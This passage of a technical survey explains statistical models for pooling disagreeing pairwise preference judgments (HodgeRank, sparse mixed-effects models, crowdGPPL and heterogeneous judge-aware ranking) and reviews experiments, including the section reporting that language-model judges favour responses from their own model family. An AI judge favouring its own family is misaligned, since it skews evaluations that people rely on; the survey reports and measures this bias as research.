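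The cycle appears because a choice does not record how strong a preference is. The first judge's votes count as 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 1 for A over C, although the last gap should be the largest. The votes around the loop from A to B to C and back to A therefore add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 instead of 0. Jiang and colleagues point out that this sum is always 1 or −1 for a consistent judge, and 3 or −3 for one whose choices form a cycle. In our example it is 1 for all three judges, so it is still 1 after averaging, even though their rankings cancel out.

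If the judges instead gave the responses utilities of 3, 2 and 1 in order of preference, each response would average 2, so the consensus component would be a three-way tie rather than a cycle. Averaging utilities always produces a consensus ranking, possibly with ties, but averaging choices can produce a cycle.

Like the 70/30 vote, these margins could come from chance alone, if every judge had a 2/3 chance of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. *Localizing Preference Aggregation Conflicts* (Sargsyan, 2025) works through the same three rankings and objects that HodgeRank locates conflict between items but can't identify which judges disagree, because pooling has already discarded that information. Sargsyan instead draws a graph of the judges and marks each linked pair whose rankings differ on the items they share. In this example, all three pairs are marked.

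Sargsyan's method needs each judge's ranking and counts any disagreement as a conflict. In a simulation with 50 judges and 8 items, 174 of the 179 linked pairs of judges were in conflict. The method is therefore more useful for merging rankings that should agree than for describing differences in taste.

### Adding the judges to the model

Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation*, explain the cycles with three causes: personal rankings, position bias and noise. When judge k sees item i on the left and item j on the right, their model is

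y(k, i, j) = [c(i) + d(k, i)] − [c(j) + d(k, j)] + g(k) + noise.

Here y is 1 if the judge chooses the left item and −1 otherwise. The common score c and the personal departure d have the same roles as in the basic equation, and g(k) is the judge's position bias, a tendency to click on one side whatever is there. (Statisticians call this a mixed-effects model because it combines effects common to everyone with effects that vary between judges.)

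A judge's preference between two items can be distinguished from a bias towards one side of the screen by showing the items in both arrangements. Suppose a judge prefers A to B by 0.4 and has a bias of 0.3 towards the left. When A is on the left, the expected value of y is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so the judge chooses A 85% of the time. When A is on the right, its expected advantage is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so the judge chooses it 55% of the time. The average of 0.7 and 0.1 is the preference, 0.4, and half their difference is the bias, 0.3. This calculation needs data from both arrangements, so the software has to vary which side each item appears on.

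The model has far too many unknowns to fit without further assumptions. In one of the datasets, 340 judges made 8,823 comparisons among 261 colleges. One departure for each pair of judge and college, plus one position bias per judge, makes 89,080 unknowns, or about ten per comparison. Xu and colleagues therefore assume that most judges follow the common ranking and only a few depart from it. They argue that this assumption is natural in a well-controlled crowdsourcing task.

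They impose the assumption with a penalty on

sum over judges of |g(k)| + √(sum over items of d(k, i)²).

The square root is the length of the vector of a judge's departures from the common ranking. The penalty is proportional to this length, so it applies even to slight departures, and the model sets all of a judge's departures to exactly zero unless the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty. A judge therefore departs either on the items in general or on none of them. Shrinkage would instead give every judge some departure and make the poorly supported ones small.

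### The regularisation path

Nobody knows in advance how many exceptions to allow. The algorithm therefore produces a whole sequence of models, called a regularisation path, which begins with no exceptions and gradually admits more:

1. Set every departure and position bias to zero and fit the common scores to all the comparisons. This is ordinary HodgeRank.
2. Subtract the model's predictions from the actual choices to get the errors.
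3. For each judge, add a small fraction of the errors to a running total for each item, positive if the judge favoured the item more than predicted and negative if less. Keep a separate total for the left side. Random errors mostly cancel in these totals, while a consistent departure accumulates.
4. Leave the judge's departures at zero until the combined length of the item totals exceeds a threshold. After that, give the judge departures in the direction of the totals. Apply the same rule to the position bias.
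5. Refit the common scores after subtracting the current departures and biases from the data.
6. Repeat from step 2.

Judges who disagree strongly with the common ranking and gave many comparisons cross the threshold first. A judge whose total grows by 0.01 per round crosses it after 100 rounds. Another who disagrees just as strongly but gave a fifth as many comparisons adds 0.002 per round and needs 500 rounds. If the path continues long enough, almost every judge departs from the common ranking and the model begins to fit noise.

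Xu and colleagues choose the stopping point by cross-validation. They divide the training comparisons into several parts, run the path without one part, and measure how well each point on the path predicts that part. They repeat this for each part and stop at the point with the lowest average error. In the example, stopping at round 300 would make the first judge an exception and leave the second with the common ranking. A departure of zero may therefore mean that the judge agrees with the consensus, or that the judge gave too few labels to show otherwise.

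### The first experiments

In 2016, Xu and colleagues compared this model with HodgeRank on simulated data and on three crowdsourced datasets. They fitted both models to 70% of the comparisons and tested them on the rest, using 20 random splits. In the crowdsourced datasets, judges chose which of two faces looked older, which of two distorted copies of an image had better quality, or which of two colleges they would rather attend.

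| Data | Judges | Comparisons | HodgeRank error | Mixed-effects error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 30 items | 500 | 150,494 | 0.130 | 0.095 |
| Ages of 30 faces | 94 | 14,011 | 0.572 | 0.446 |
| Image quality, one of 15 sets | 342 in all sets | 52,043 in all sets | 0.514 | 0.324 |
| 261 colleges | 340 | 8,823 | 0.822 | 0.720 |

The paper does not define the error, but it is probably the mean squared error. It cannot be the share of wrong predictions, because 0.822 would be much worse than guessing. The noise in the simulation had a variance of 0.09, and no model could get a mean squared error below that on average. If the error is the mean squared error, HodgeRank exceeded this minimum by 0.040 and the mixed-effects model by only 0.005.

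The simulation also tested the sparsity assumption fairly hard, because each judge had a 40% chance of having personal departures from the common ranking. But the departures were random and independent, so they largely cancelled in the average, and each judge made at least 100 comparisons. Real judges often make fewer. In the college data, judges averaged about 26 comparisons, and the method gave only 7 of the 340 a personal ranking at the chosen stopping point. Xu and colleagues explain that other judges seemed to depart substantially from the common ranking but had made too few comparisons.

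In the face data, some of the earliest judges to depart had rankings that nearly reversed the common one. These reversals presumably did not reflect preferences, since the question had a correct answer. A judge who misread the instructions and chose the younger face would produce the same pattern. Another judge, who also departed widely from the common ranking, correctly placed a 51-year-old above a 46-year-old, a pair that the common ranking had in the wrong order. So it can be worth keeping an unusual judge's ranking instead of giving that judge's votes less weight.

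The position biases were easier to check. For the images, one judge had clicked left 96 times and right 0 times, and several others showed the same pattern. Xu and colleagues found that the website had selected the left button by default, so lazy judges could accept it. The evidence was less clear for other flagged judges. One of the ten most biased judges in the college data had clicked left 253 times and right 324 times. That is about three standard deviations from an even split, which could happen to one of 340 judges by chance.

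### Item features and groups of judges

Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *From Social to Individuals*, extended the model in three ways. They described items by features, so the common score is a weighted sum of features and a judge's departures from it are differences in the weights. This allows predictions about items nobody has compared yet. They also made Bradley–Terry an alternative to least squares, and let departures belong to groups of people.

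The new experiments report the share of held-out comparisons that each method predicted incorrectly.

| Data | Judges | HodgeRank | Departures, least squares | Departures, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 20 items | 100 | 31.0% | 18.9% | 18.0% |
| MovieLens, 100 films | 420 | 43.6% | 33.2% | 32.8% |
| Image quality, one set | 342 in all sets | 18.7% | 10.9% | 7.1% |
| 261 colleges | 340 | 31.1% | 26.7% | 25.6% |

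The models with departures also beat six other methods that fit one ranking for everyone. Xu and colleagues converted the film ratings in MovieLens into comparisons, and every test pair included at least one film absent from the training data. The only features were 18 genres, which may be why the common ranking did little better than guessing. Knowing a person's favourite genres helped, but it is not enough to predict which of two dramas that person will prefer.

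The large improvement on image quality is weaker evidence of personal taste. A model that includes position bias can predict the choices of someone who always presses the left button without using any information about the images. The ten most biased judges made 629 comparisons in this set and chose the left image in 621. The 15 sets averaged about 3,500 comparisons each. If this set was typical, those ten judges supplied 18% of its data, and a common ranking would get about half of their choices wrong. That would account for about 9 of the 11.6 percentage points between HodgeRank and the Bradley–Terry version.

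The same data revealed a flaw in the least-squares version. Of the first ten judges to whom it gave personal rankings, nine had clicked on one side almost every time. For a judge who always clicks left, y is always 1. With a bias of 1 and no departures, the model predicts 1 plus the common gap between the items, which is wrong whenever the gap isn't zero. It can fit the judge perfectly only by adding departures that cancel the common scores. Bradley–Terry avoids this because a large bias is enough to fit such a judge closely. With a bias of 5, it predicts a left click 98% of the time when the right item is better by 1, and 99.8% when the left item is better by 1. An analyst who has only choices should therefore use the Bradley–Terry version, especially to find out who has unusual tastes.

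Xu and colleagues studied groups, a level between the population and the individual. They treated everyone with the same occupation as one judge and fitted a common preference plus a departure for each of 21 occupations. Farmers, artists and tradesmen departed from the common preference first, while homemakers, writers and self-employed people departed last. Another fit used seven age groups. People under 18 liked drama and action best, those aged 25 to 34 liked romance, and romance was the favourite again after 56. Xu and colleagues describe this as a change over a person's life, but the groups contain different people, so the differences could equally reflect when those people were born.

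These fits have two levels, with groups in place of individuals. A full three-level model would write a judge's score as

common score + group departure + personal departure.

When a person has given few labels, such a model could rely on the group's preferences. The published fits don't show how much of a person's departure from the common ranking is explained by their group, because none of them estimates group and individual departures together.

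### When the exceptions are not few

The sparse model also changes what the consensus means. In the earlier panel, 60% of the judges prefer longer answers by 2 and 40% prefer shorter ones by 2, so the average gap is 0.4. For 100 judges, a common gap of 0.4 requires 60 departures of 1.6 and 40 departures of 2.4, with a total length of 192. A common gap of 2 requires only 40 departures of 4, with a total length of 160. The penalty is therefore smaller when the common gap matches the majority's preference than when it matches the average. On the path, the minority departs first because it is further from the starting point, and the common gap then moves towards 2.

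The model can still predict what each member of the minority wants if they have given enough labels, which is an advantage over reliability models that reverse or ignore their votes. But a developer who used the common score as the target for everybody would be training on the majority's taste. With a 50/50 split, the total length is 200 for every common gap from −2 to 2, so the penalty no longer favours any of these gaps. Similarly, the three judges with circular rankings are equally far from the initial three-way tie, so all of them would depart from it at the same moment and none would follow the consensus.

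The assumption also fails when almost everyone departs a little from the common ranking, as people seem to do when they rate faces or paintings. *iSplit LBI* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) therefore divides each judge's departures into a strong part and a weak part. The strong part has the penalty described above and is zero for most judges. The weak part has a squared penalty, which allows many small departures. The model also allows ties, which occur when the noisy gap between two items is smaller than the judge's own threshold for choosing between them.

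The 2019 paper calls the strong departures "abnormal" and proposes using them to find abnormal users, who by its definition include both malicious users and people whose choices differ a lot from the majority's. The size of a departure doesn't show which kind of user made it, so removing such judges automatically would be a mistake.

The 2016 and 2018 experiments cover faces, images, films and colleges, but not chatbot responses. For chatbots, it seems risky to assume that only a few people have their own preferences. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) gives every user separate utilities and studies how many repeated comparisons per user and task are needed to rank language models by their average utility. According to the paper, even a platform with a great many comparisons may struggle to get repeated ones from any single user. *Uncertainty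 Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also lets every user differ, but keeps the problem manageable by assuming that each user's scores depend on a small number of hidden item features.

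## Describing disagreement by a few shared dimensions

When most judges depart from the consensus, an analyst cannot treat departures as rare exceptions, but estimating a separate departure for every judge and item is rarely possible. Simpson and Gurevych used a dataset in which 1,442 people compared 1,052 arguments from online debates, so there would be about 1.5 million departures to estimate. A typical training set had 16,398 comparisons, or about 11 per person. Eleven comparisons involve at most 22 arguments, so they would provide no information about a person's departures on the other 1,030.

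A low-rank model assumes that the departures follow a few patterns that judges share:

d(k, i) = w(k, 1) × v(i, 1) + … + w(k, r) × v(i, r).

Here v(i, 1) is the position of item i on the first dimension, w(k, 1) is judge k's weight on that dimension, and r is the number of dimensions, called the rank. One dimension might run from short answers to long ones. A judge who likes long answers would have a positive weight on it, a judge who likes short answers a negative weight, and a judge who doesn't care about length a weight of zero. With five dimensions, the debate data would need 5 × (1,442 + 1,052) = 12,470 unknowns for the departures instead of 1.5 million. That is still close to the number of comparisons, so low-rank models usually need shrinkage as well.

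The analyst doesn't have to name the dimensions in advance, because they come from patterns in who agrees with whom. Suppose the consensus is tied on A against B and on C against D. Half the judges prefer A and C by a gap of 2, and the other half prefer B and D by 2. One dimension describes this split, with A and C at one end and B and D at the other. If a new judge picks A over B once, there is an 88% chance that this judge belongs to the first half, and the model predicts with probability 0.79 that the judge will pick C over D. After three such choices on different pairs that divide the panel the same way, the probability for a fourth pair rises to 0.88. If the model instead used a separate departure from the consensus for each judge on every item, its prediction for C over D would stay at 0.50 however often the judge chose A over B.

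The model uses other judges' labels to estimate which items go together, so it needs only a few labels from a new judge to place that judge on the shared dimensions. The disadvantage is that the model treats a taste peculiar to one judge or one item as noise, because such a taste fits none of the shared dimensions.

### Consensus and departures as functions of the text

Low-rank models of pairwise choices existed before 2019, but by Simpson and Gurevych's account none of them estimated the consensus and the personal preferences together in a fully Bayesian way. Their model, crowdGPPL, does so with

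u(k, i) = c(i) + w(k, 1) × v(i, 1) + … + w(k, r) × v(i, r).

The consensus c and the positions v are functions of an item's features, such as a numerical summary of its text. The weights w can depend on features of the judge, such as age or region. The probability of choosing A over B is Φ(u(k, A) − u(k, B)), where the normal curve Φ replaces the logistic curve of Bradley–Terry.

The prior for each of these functions is a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Before any labels arrive, this prior centres every value on zero and makes similar items likely to have similar values. A formula called the kernel turns the distance between two items' features into a correlation. If two arguments have a correlation of 0.9 and the labels show that one has a value of 1, the expected value of the other is 0.9. If their correlation were only 0.1, the expected value would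 be 0.1.

The model can therefore use what it has learned about similar arguments to score one that nobody has judged. If there are no similar arguments, the score shrinks towards zero. The model can predict a new judge's weights in the same way if the judge's features are known. Without features, a new judge's expected weight is zero on every dimension, so the model predicts the consensus until that judge's labels change the weights.

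The priors also remove the need to choose the number of dimensions exactly. The model estimates a separate variance for each dimension from the data, and this switches off a dimension that isn't needed. As a simplified example, suppose that chance alone would give the raw estimates of the item positions a variance of 1.

| Dimension | Variance of raw estimates | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
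|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure chance | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Real, with a true variance of 4 | 5 | 1 | 1.75 | 2.66 | 3.37 | 4 |

In each round, the model shrinks the positions by an amount that depends on the current variance, then re-estimates the variance from the shrunken positions, allowing for their uncertainty. If the dimension reflects only chance, smaller positions lead to a smaller variance, which shrinks the positions further. Simpson and Gurevych allowed 20 dimensions for one dataset and 50 for another, and many of these dimensions ended up with variances too small to affect most predictions.

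An exact fit isn't feasible, so the method approximates the uncertainty in the unknowns with normal distributions. Each step of the fit uses a random batch of labels and a fixed number of representative items, so memory use doesn't grow with the dataset.

### Sushi

Simpson and Gurevych first tested personal predictions on sushi rankings. Each person had ranked ten kinds of sushi, and the researchers turned the rankings into comparisons. One test used 100 people who had all ranked the same ten kinds, with 5 or 20 training comparisons per person. Another used 5,000 people, 100 kinds of sushi and 10 training comparisons per person. The table shows held-out accuracy.

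| Model | 100 people, 5 comparisons each | 100 people, 20 each | 5,000 people, 10 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Separate model for each person | 67% | 83% | 75% |
| crowdGPPL | 71% | 84% | 76% |
| crowdGPPL without judge features | 70% | 85% | 78% |
| crowdGPPL without judge features or consensus | 68% | 84% | 76% |

Tastes in sushi clearly differ, since every personal model beat the pooled one. Sharing information across people helped most when each person had made 5 comparisons, where crowdGPPL was 4 points ahead of separate models. With 20 comparisons each, its lead was only 1 point. Ten kinds of sushi make 45 pairs, so 20 comparisons cover 44% of them.

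Sharing dimensions didn't always help. In the test with 5,000 people, separate models ranked each person's items better, with a Kendall's rank correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.54 to 0.58 for the versions of crowdGPPL. This correlation is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Knowing a person's region, age group and gender also brought no consistent benefit, which suggests that these features would poorly predict a new judge's taste.

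Comparisons from a single ranking never contradict each other, so these data contain no occasion noise. Accuracy on real comparisons would probably be lower.

### Convincing arguments

The debate data are a harder test. Paid online crowd workers had read pairs of arguments and chosen the more convincing one. The arguments covered both sides of 16 topics. Simpson and Gurevych trained on 31 of the 32 sides and tested on the other, so every test argument was new to the model. They also took the reliabilities from Crowd-BT, the model that treats disagreement as error, and added a Gaussian process to extend its utilities to new arguments.

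| Model | Consensus accuracy | Consensus rank correlation | Individual accuracy | Individual accuracy, workers with over 50 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 77% | 0.50 | 71% | 72% |
| Crowd-BT with Gaussian process | 75% | 0.45 | 69% | 71% |
| crowdGPPL | 79% | 0.53 | 72% | 74% |
| crowdGPPL without consensus | – | – | 68% | 74% |

Modelling individuals improved the consensus estimate by 2 points in accuracy and 0.03 in rank correlation, and the gain in rank correlation was statistically significant. This is probably because, when an argument's few judges share an unusual taste, crowdGPPL can attribute part of their praise to that taste instead of to the consensus. However, the predicted probabilities did not improve. Their average error, measured by cross-entropy, was 0.52 for crowdGPPL and 0.51 for the pooled model.

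Crowd-BT did worse than simple pooling, as one might expect if it treated unusual opinions as errors. But it estimated the utilities before fitting the Gaussian process, and some of the gap in performance could come from doing this in two steps.

The gain for individuals was only 1 point across all workers and 2 points for those with more than 50 comparisons. On average, only 31 workers in each training set had given that many. For everyone else, the model's predictions relied mostly on the consensus, and removing it lowered individual accuracy from 72% to 68%. Nobody repeated a comparison in this test, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 28% error comes from tastes that the model missed and how much from occasion noise.

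CrowdGPPL has no separate sensitivity for each judge. It can represent a careless judge only by adding a dimension that resembles the consensus and giving that judge a negative weight on it, so the same weights can reflect both carelessness and unusual taste. Its consensus only approximates the panel's average, because the prior pulls the weights towards zero without forcing them to average zero.

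### Adding sensitivity

Yu and colleagues address both points with heterogeneous judge-aware ranking (HJA), in which

log-odds of choosing i over j = s(k) × [c(i) − c(j)] + w(k, 1) × [v(i, 1) − v(j, 1)] + … + w(k, r) × [v(i, r) − v(j, r)].

With no dimensions, this model reduces to the sensitivity model that Xu and colleagues used to rank chatbots from the votes of AI judges. HJA uses no item features, so it cannot score an item that no judge has compared.

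The sensitivity in HJA multiplies only the consensus, whereas in the basic equation it multiplied all of a judge's utilities. A judge can therefore respond weakly to the consensus and still have strong, consistent preferences of another kind. The sensitivity is negative for a judge who systematically opposes the consensus.

The earlier example of the coding expert and the two generalists shows how the parts fit together. Yu and colleagues give the judges these scores for the correct program (A), the polished one with the fatal bug (B) and an incomplete one (C):

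| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Each generalist | −0.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| Average of the three judges | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The expert prefers A to B by 0.5 and so chooses A 62% of the time. Each generalist prefers B by 1.75 and chooses A 15% of the time. If each judge contributes the same number of comparisons, A beats B with probability (0.622 + 0.148 + 0.148) / 3 = 0.306, so a pooled model ranks B first. HJA recovers all three judges' scores, including the expert's preference for A.

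HJA's consensus still ranks B first, because B has the highest average. HJA makes the expert's disagreement visible, but the comparisons don't show which judge is the expert. A developer who wants working code has to learn that from another source.

### Why the likelihood does not fix the split

With enough comparisons, the data determine each judge's scores up to a constant, but not how much of those scores is consensus. In the coding example, there are at least three ways to split the scores into consensus and individual preference, each with one dimension.

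| Split | Consensus for A, B, C | Sensitivity: expert, generalists | Positions of A, B, C | Weight: expert, generalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average as consensus | 0, 1, −1 | 1, 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, −0.5 |
| Expert as consensus | 1, 0.5, −1.5 | 1, 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, −1.5 |
| Average, overlapping dimension | 0, 1, −1 | 0, 1.5 | 1, 0.5, −1.5 | 1, −0.5 |

All three splits reproduce the judges' scores exactly. For instance, if the expert is taken as the consensus, a generalist's score for B is 0.5 + (−1.5) × (−0.5) = 1.25. Every choice therefore has the same probability under all three splits, and no number of comparisons could distinguish them. But the splits differ on whether A or B has the higher consensus score, and on whether the expert's scores depend on the consensus at all.

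Yu and colleagues choose one split by imposing constraints:

- **Centring:** The consensus scores sum to zero over the items, and so do the positions on each dimension. This fixes the overall level, which comparisons never determine.
- **Unit of sensitivity:** The sensitivities average 1, which fixes the scale.
- **Balanced departures:** The judges' weights on each dimension sum to zero. Together with the unit of sensitivity, this makes the consensus the average of the judges' scores, and it rules out the split with the expert as the consensus.
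- **Orthogonality:** If an analyst multiplies each item's position on a dimension by its consensus score, the products sum to zero. For the split with the average as consensus, they are 0, −0.5 and 0.5. For the overlapping dimension they are 0, 0.5 and 1.5, so the constraint rules it out.
- **Order of dimensions:** The dimensions are orthogonal to each other, have a fixed length, and run from the strongest to the weakest.

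The data cannot contradict any of these five conventions, because they leave the possible choice probabilities unchanged. The assumption that a few dimensions are enough is testable. Centring, the unit of sensitivity and the order of the dimensions only affect how the results are expressed. But balanced departures and orthogonality define what "consensus" and "sensitivity" mean, so a different choice would lead to different conclusions about the same judges.

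The constraints give a unique answer, apart from the signs of the dimensions, only if the items' average scores aren't all equal and no two dimensions are equally strong. For example, if three judges have circular rankings and their scores average to a three-way tie, there is no consensus for them to be sensitive to.

The tenth judge from the earlier panel, who differs from the other nine only in preferring short answers, illustrates both the benefit and a side effect of orthogonality. Suppose the panel judges four responses that cover every combination of correct or wrong with long or short. Under HJA's definitions, the tenth judge has a sensitivity of 0.12 and large departures. A coin flipper would have a sensitivity of 0 and no departures, so HJA distinguishes the two judges, which the sensitivity models fail to do.

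However, the tenth judge cares about correctness as much as any other judge, despite the sensitivity of 0.12. The dimension also mixes correctness and length, with correct, short answers at one end and wrong, long ones at the other, because a dimension for length alone would not be orthogonal to the consensus. An analyst naming the dimension might wrongly conclude that the judges disagree about correctness. It is safer to examine a judge's full scores, which don't depend on how the model splits them.

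### Fitting the model

Yu and colleagues fit HJA by alternating between the judges and the items:

1. Fit a pooled Bradley–Terry model for the consensus, set every sensitivity to 1, and fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each judge. Take the strongest patterns in the differences between the judges' scores and the consensus as the starting dimensions.
2. Hold the consensus and the item positions fixed. Update the judges' sensitivities and weights to improve the likelihood, with a small penalty on large changes from the previous round.
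3. Hold the sensitivities and weights fixed, and update the consensus and the positions in the same way.
4. Restore the constraints without changing any judge's scores.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the likelihood stops improving.

The fourth step is necessary because the updates can make a dimension overlap with the consensus. Suppose they produce the overlapping split from the coding example. The products of positions and consensus scores sum to 2, as do the squared consensus scores, so the dimension contains 2 / 2 = 1 times the consensus. Subtracting this from the positions leaves 1, −0.5 and −0.5. To compensate, the algorithm adds each judge's weight to that judge's sensitivity, which raises the expert's sensitivity from 0 to 1 and lowers the generalists' from 1.5 to 1. In simulations, leaving out this step made the estimated scores less accurate but preserved much of the ranking.

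The likelihood can have several peaks, and the algorithm is certain to reach the right one only if it starts near it.

Yu and colleagues recommend using cross-validation to choose the number of dimensions for real data. In simulations without individual preferences, it selected zero dimensions in all 50 runs. With 10% of the labels flipped at random, it still selected zero in 48 of 50, so random errors alone rarely produced a false dimension. When judges differed along one real dimension, it never selected zero. But a result of zero doesn't prove that judges agree, since their differences may be too small or too irregular to detect.

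The confidence intervals depend on how much information each comparison adds, which is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the choice. This factor is 0.25 for an even choice and about 0.05 for a choice with a probability of 0.95. The method sums the information, accounting for how each comparison depends on each unknown, and inverts the total to get standard errors. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the interval for the consensus gap between two items includes zero, their order is uncertain.

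These intervals account for chance in the judges' choices, but not in which judges are on the panel. With three judges and a million comparisons, the intervals would be very narrow, even though three other judges might have a different consensus.

### A simulation with hidden expertise

Yu and colleagues also tested HJA on simulated data that don't follow its equation. Nine judges each made 4,800 comparisons among 12 items, on tasks that were 65% coding and 35% maths. Six judges could judge only maths and three only coding, and each guessed almost at random on the other subject. Item A was better at coding and item B at maths. The models received no labels showing whether a task was coding or maths.

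A maths judge guesses on coding tasks and picks B on maths tasks, and so chooses A over B about 33% of the time. A coding judge chooses A about 82% of the time. Across the nine judges, A wins an average of 49% of its comparisons with B. But A leads B by an average of 1.14 in the scores that Yu and colleagues used to generate the choices, weighted by how often each kind of task occurs.

| Model | Runs with A ranked above B | Held-out accuracy |
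|---|---|---|
| HJA | 48 of 50 | 71.4% |
| Sensitivity only | 35 of 50 | 54.2% |
| Pooled | 0 of 50 | 55.1% |

Cross-validation chose a single dimension in 49 of the 50 runs. This matches the contrast between coding and maths, a real difference between the judges that the model detected without any labels for it.

Whether A should rank first is more debatable. Six of the nine judges choose B more often than A, so a majority of judges would rank B first. A leads in the average only because the three coding judges favour it strongly enough to outweigh the other six. The test therefore suits a method that defines the consensus as an average. The gain in held-out accuracy is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on that definition.

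### Results for AI judges

The real data came from four collections that Xu and colleagues assembled. Each item is a language model, so a judge's score for an item summarises many prompts. If a judge prefers one model's code and another model's poetry, HJA treats the variation between prompts as noise. The table shows held-out accuracy.

| Data | Judges | Items | Comparisons | HJA | Sensitivity only | Pooled |
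|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 10 | 20 | 9,937 | 65% | 58% | 58% |
| MT-Bench | 20 | 6 | 9,706 | 76% | 70% | 70% |
| UltraFeedback | 20 | 17 | 9,726 | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| In-house | 18 | 45 | 35,839 | 62% | 61% | 61% |

All the judges in these four collections are language models, which is easy to miss because Chatbot Arena is best known for votes by people, and Yu and colleagues describe their data from it as crowdsourced. HJA's results therefore show that AI judges differ in systematic ways, but unlike the sushi and debate experiments, which used human judges, they provide little evidence of how well HJA would work for human annotators.

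As expected, adding only a sensitivity hardly changed the accuracy, so the dimensions account for nearly all of HJA's gain. On the in-house data, the dimensions added only 1 point. Scarce data probably don't explain this, since the in-house data have about 44 comparisons for every judge-and-item score, while UltraFeedback has about 29 and showed a gain of 8 points. Perhaps the in-house judges differ less, or differ in ways that a few dimensions can't describe.

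HJA was usually more stable when Yu and colleagues added noisy judges. With ten of them, it scored 0.82 on Chatbot Arena for reproducing its own original ranking, compared with 0.46 for the sensitivity model and 0.21 for the pooled model. On the in-house data the scores were 0.33, 0.36 and 0.12. (A stable ranking can still be wrong.)

The methods were much less robust to systematic bias. Yu and colleagues added one judge who always chose items in the bottom third of HJA's original ranking over those in the top two-thirds, and who supplied about as many comparisons as all the other judges combined. They then correlated each method's new ranking with its old one.

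| Data | HJA | Sensitivity only | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| MT-Bench | 0.23 | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.62 | −0.27 | −0.26 |
| In-house | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

On the in-house data, all three methods partly reversed their rankings. HJA did better on the other three datasets, but a correlation of 0.17 or 0.23 means little of the original ranking was preserved. Its correlation of 0.62 on UltraFeedback also varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.33. The sensitivity model had not converged when its fit stopped, so its figures may understate how well it can perform.

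Defining consensus as an average of scores is probably part of the problem. Even when every judge has equal weight, the average gives more influence to judges with larger gaps between their scores, and a judge who always chooses consistently appears to have enormous gaps. If ten judges prefer A by 1 and one prefers B by 15, the average favours B by about 0.45.

### Do AI judges favour their own family?

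The judge GLM-4.5-Air had a similar influence in the real data. It had the highest estimated sensitivity and unusually large departures. When Yu and colleagues removed it and refitted the model to MT-Bench and UltraFeedback, another judge, Llama-4-Scout, which had looked random, now appeared moderately sensitive. Sensitivities are relative to the rest of the panel, so it helps to refit without any extreme judge before drawing conclusions about the others.

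Departures can also show whether a judge favours models from its own family. Yu and colleagues saw no such favouritism in Chatbot Arena after removing GLM-4.5-Air, but in the in-house data, judges from the same family tended to have similar preferences.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested family favouritism more directly, using four families of openly available models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Every family judged every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge assessed its own responses. A response's support was its average result over the two orders, so the comparison counted as a tie if the judge chose a different response when the order was reversed.

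Awuni and colleagues measure favouritism by comparing different judges' support for the same family, which removes the item effect and leaves the interaction between judge and item. Subtracting a judge's support for other families from its support for its own would not isolate favouritism, because the difference also rises with the quality of the family's responses.

| Family | Support from own judge | Average support from other judges | Obvious measure | Corrected measure |
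|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 16.0 points | 7.6 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 points | 7.6 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 5.7 points | 8.4 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 5.6 points | 3.4 points |

The Qwen and Yi judges each supported their own family 7.6 points more than the other judges did. The obvious measure makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi impartial because Qwen's responses were the strongest overall and Yi's the weakest. The average own-family preference across the four families was 6.7 points, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4.

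A judge might prefer its own family's text because it recognises real qualities that other judges miss. Awuni and colleagues tested this by controlling for the verdicts of two human annotators, which hardly changed the estimated preference. But the annotators agreed on only two thirds of the pairs, so small differences in quality could remain. Judges also gave text from their own family about twice the probability per token (a word or part of a word), and controlling for this familiarity reduced the estimated preference by 61%.

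The same judges reversed their choice in 55.4% of cases when the two responses swapped places. Random choices would reverse 50% of the time, so some judges were clearly choosing by position. Counting reversals as ties cancels this bias, but it also hides any family preference on those pairs. HJA has no term for position, so if some models appeared first more often than others, it could wrongly attribute a judge's habit of choosing the first response to a preference for those models.

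Other studies found less consistent favouritism. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to their own families, but that Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), the newer models GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 scored explanations of parts of neural networks. Each gave its own family a slightly higher accuracy score than the other judge did, but GPT-5.4 rated its own family's descriptions lower than Gemini did. Two judges are too few to support a general conclusion, and the models that Awuni and colleagues tested, from four families, all date from 2024. Favouritism probably depends on the judge and the task, so it needs checking for each new panel.

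Low-rank models are poorly suited to that check. If judges from four families all favour their own family equally, describing the pattern takes three dimensions of equal strength, and a single dimension captures only a third of the variance. One dimension can represent the difference between Qwen's and Llama's preferences, but it cannot also represent Gemma's and Yi's separate preferences for their own families. Yu and colleagues used one dimension to examine the judges' departures in the Chatbot Arena data, so they could have missed a preference of this kind. Comparing different judges' support for the same family requires no assumption about the number of dimensions.

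## The split inside reward models for language models

Unlike HJA, a reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared yet, so it must work from the text, as crowdGPPL did. Current reward models use a language model's internal numerical summary of the text. Recent methods use this summary to score a response separately for each person, and one of them divides that score into a population part and a personal part.

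### From a response to a vector

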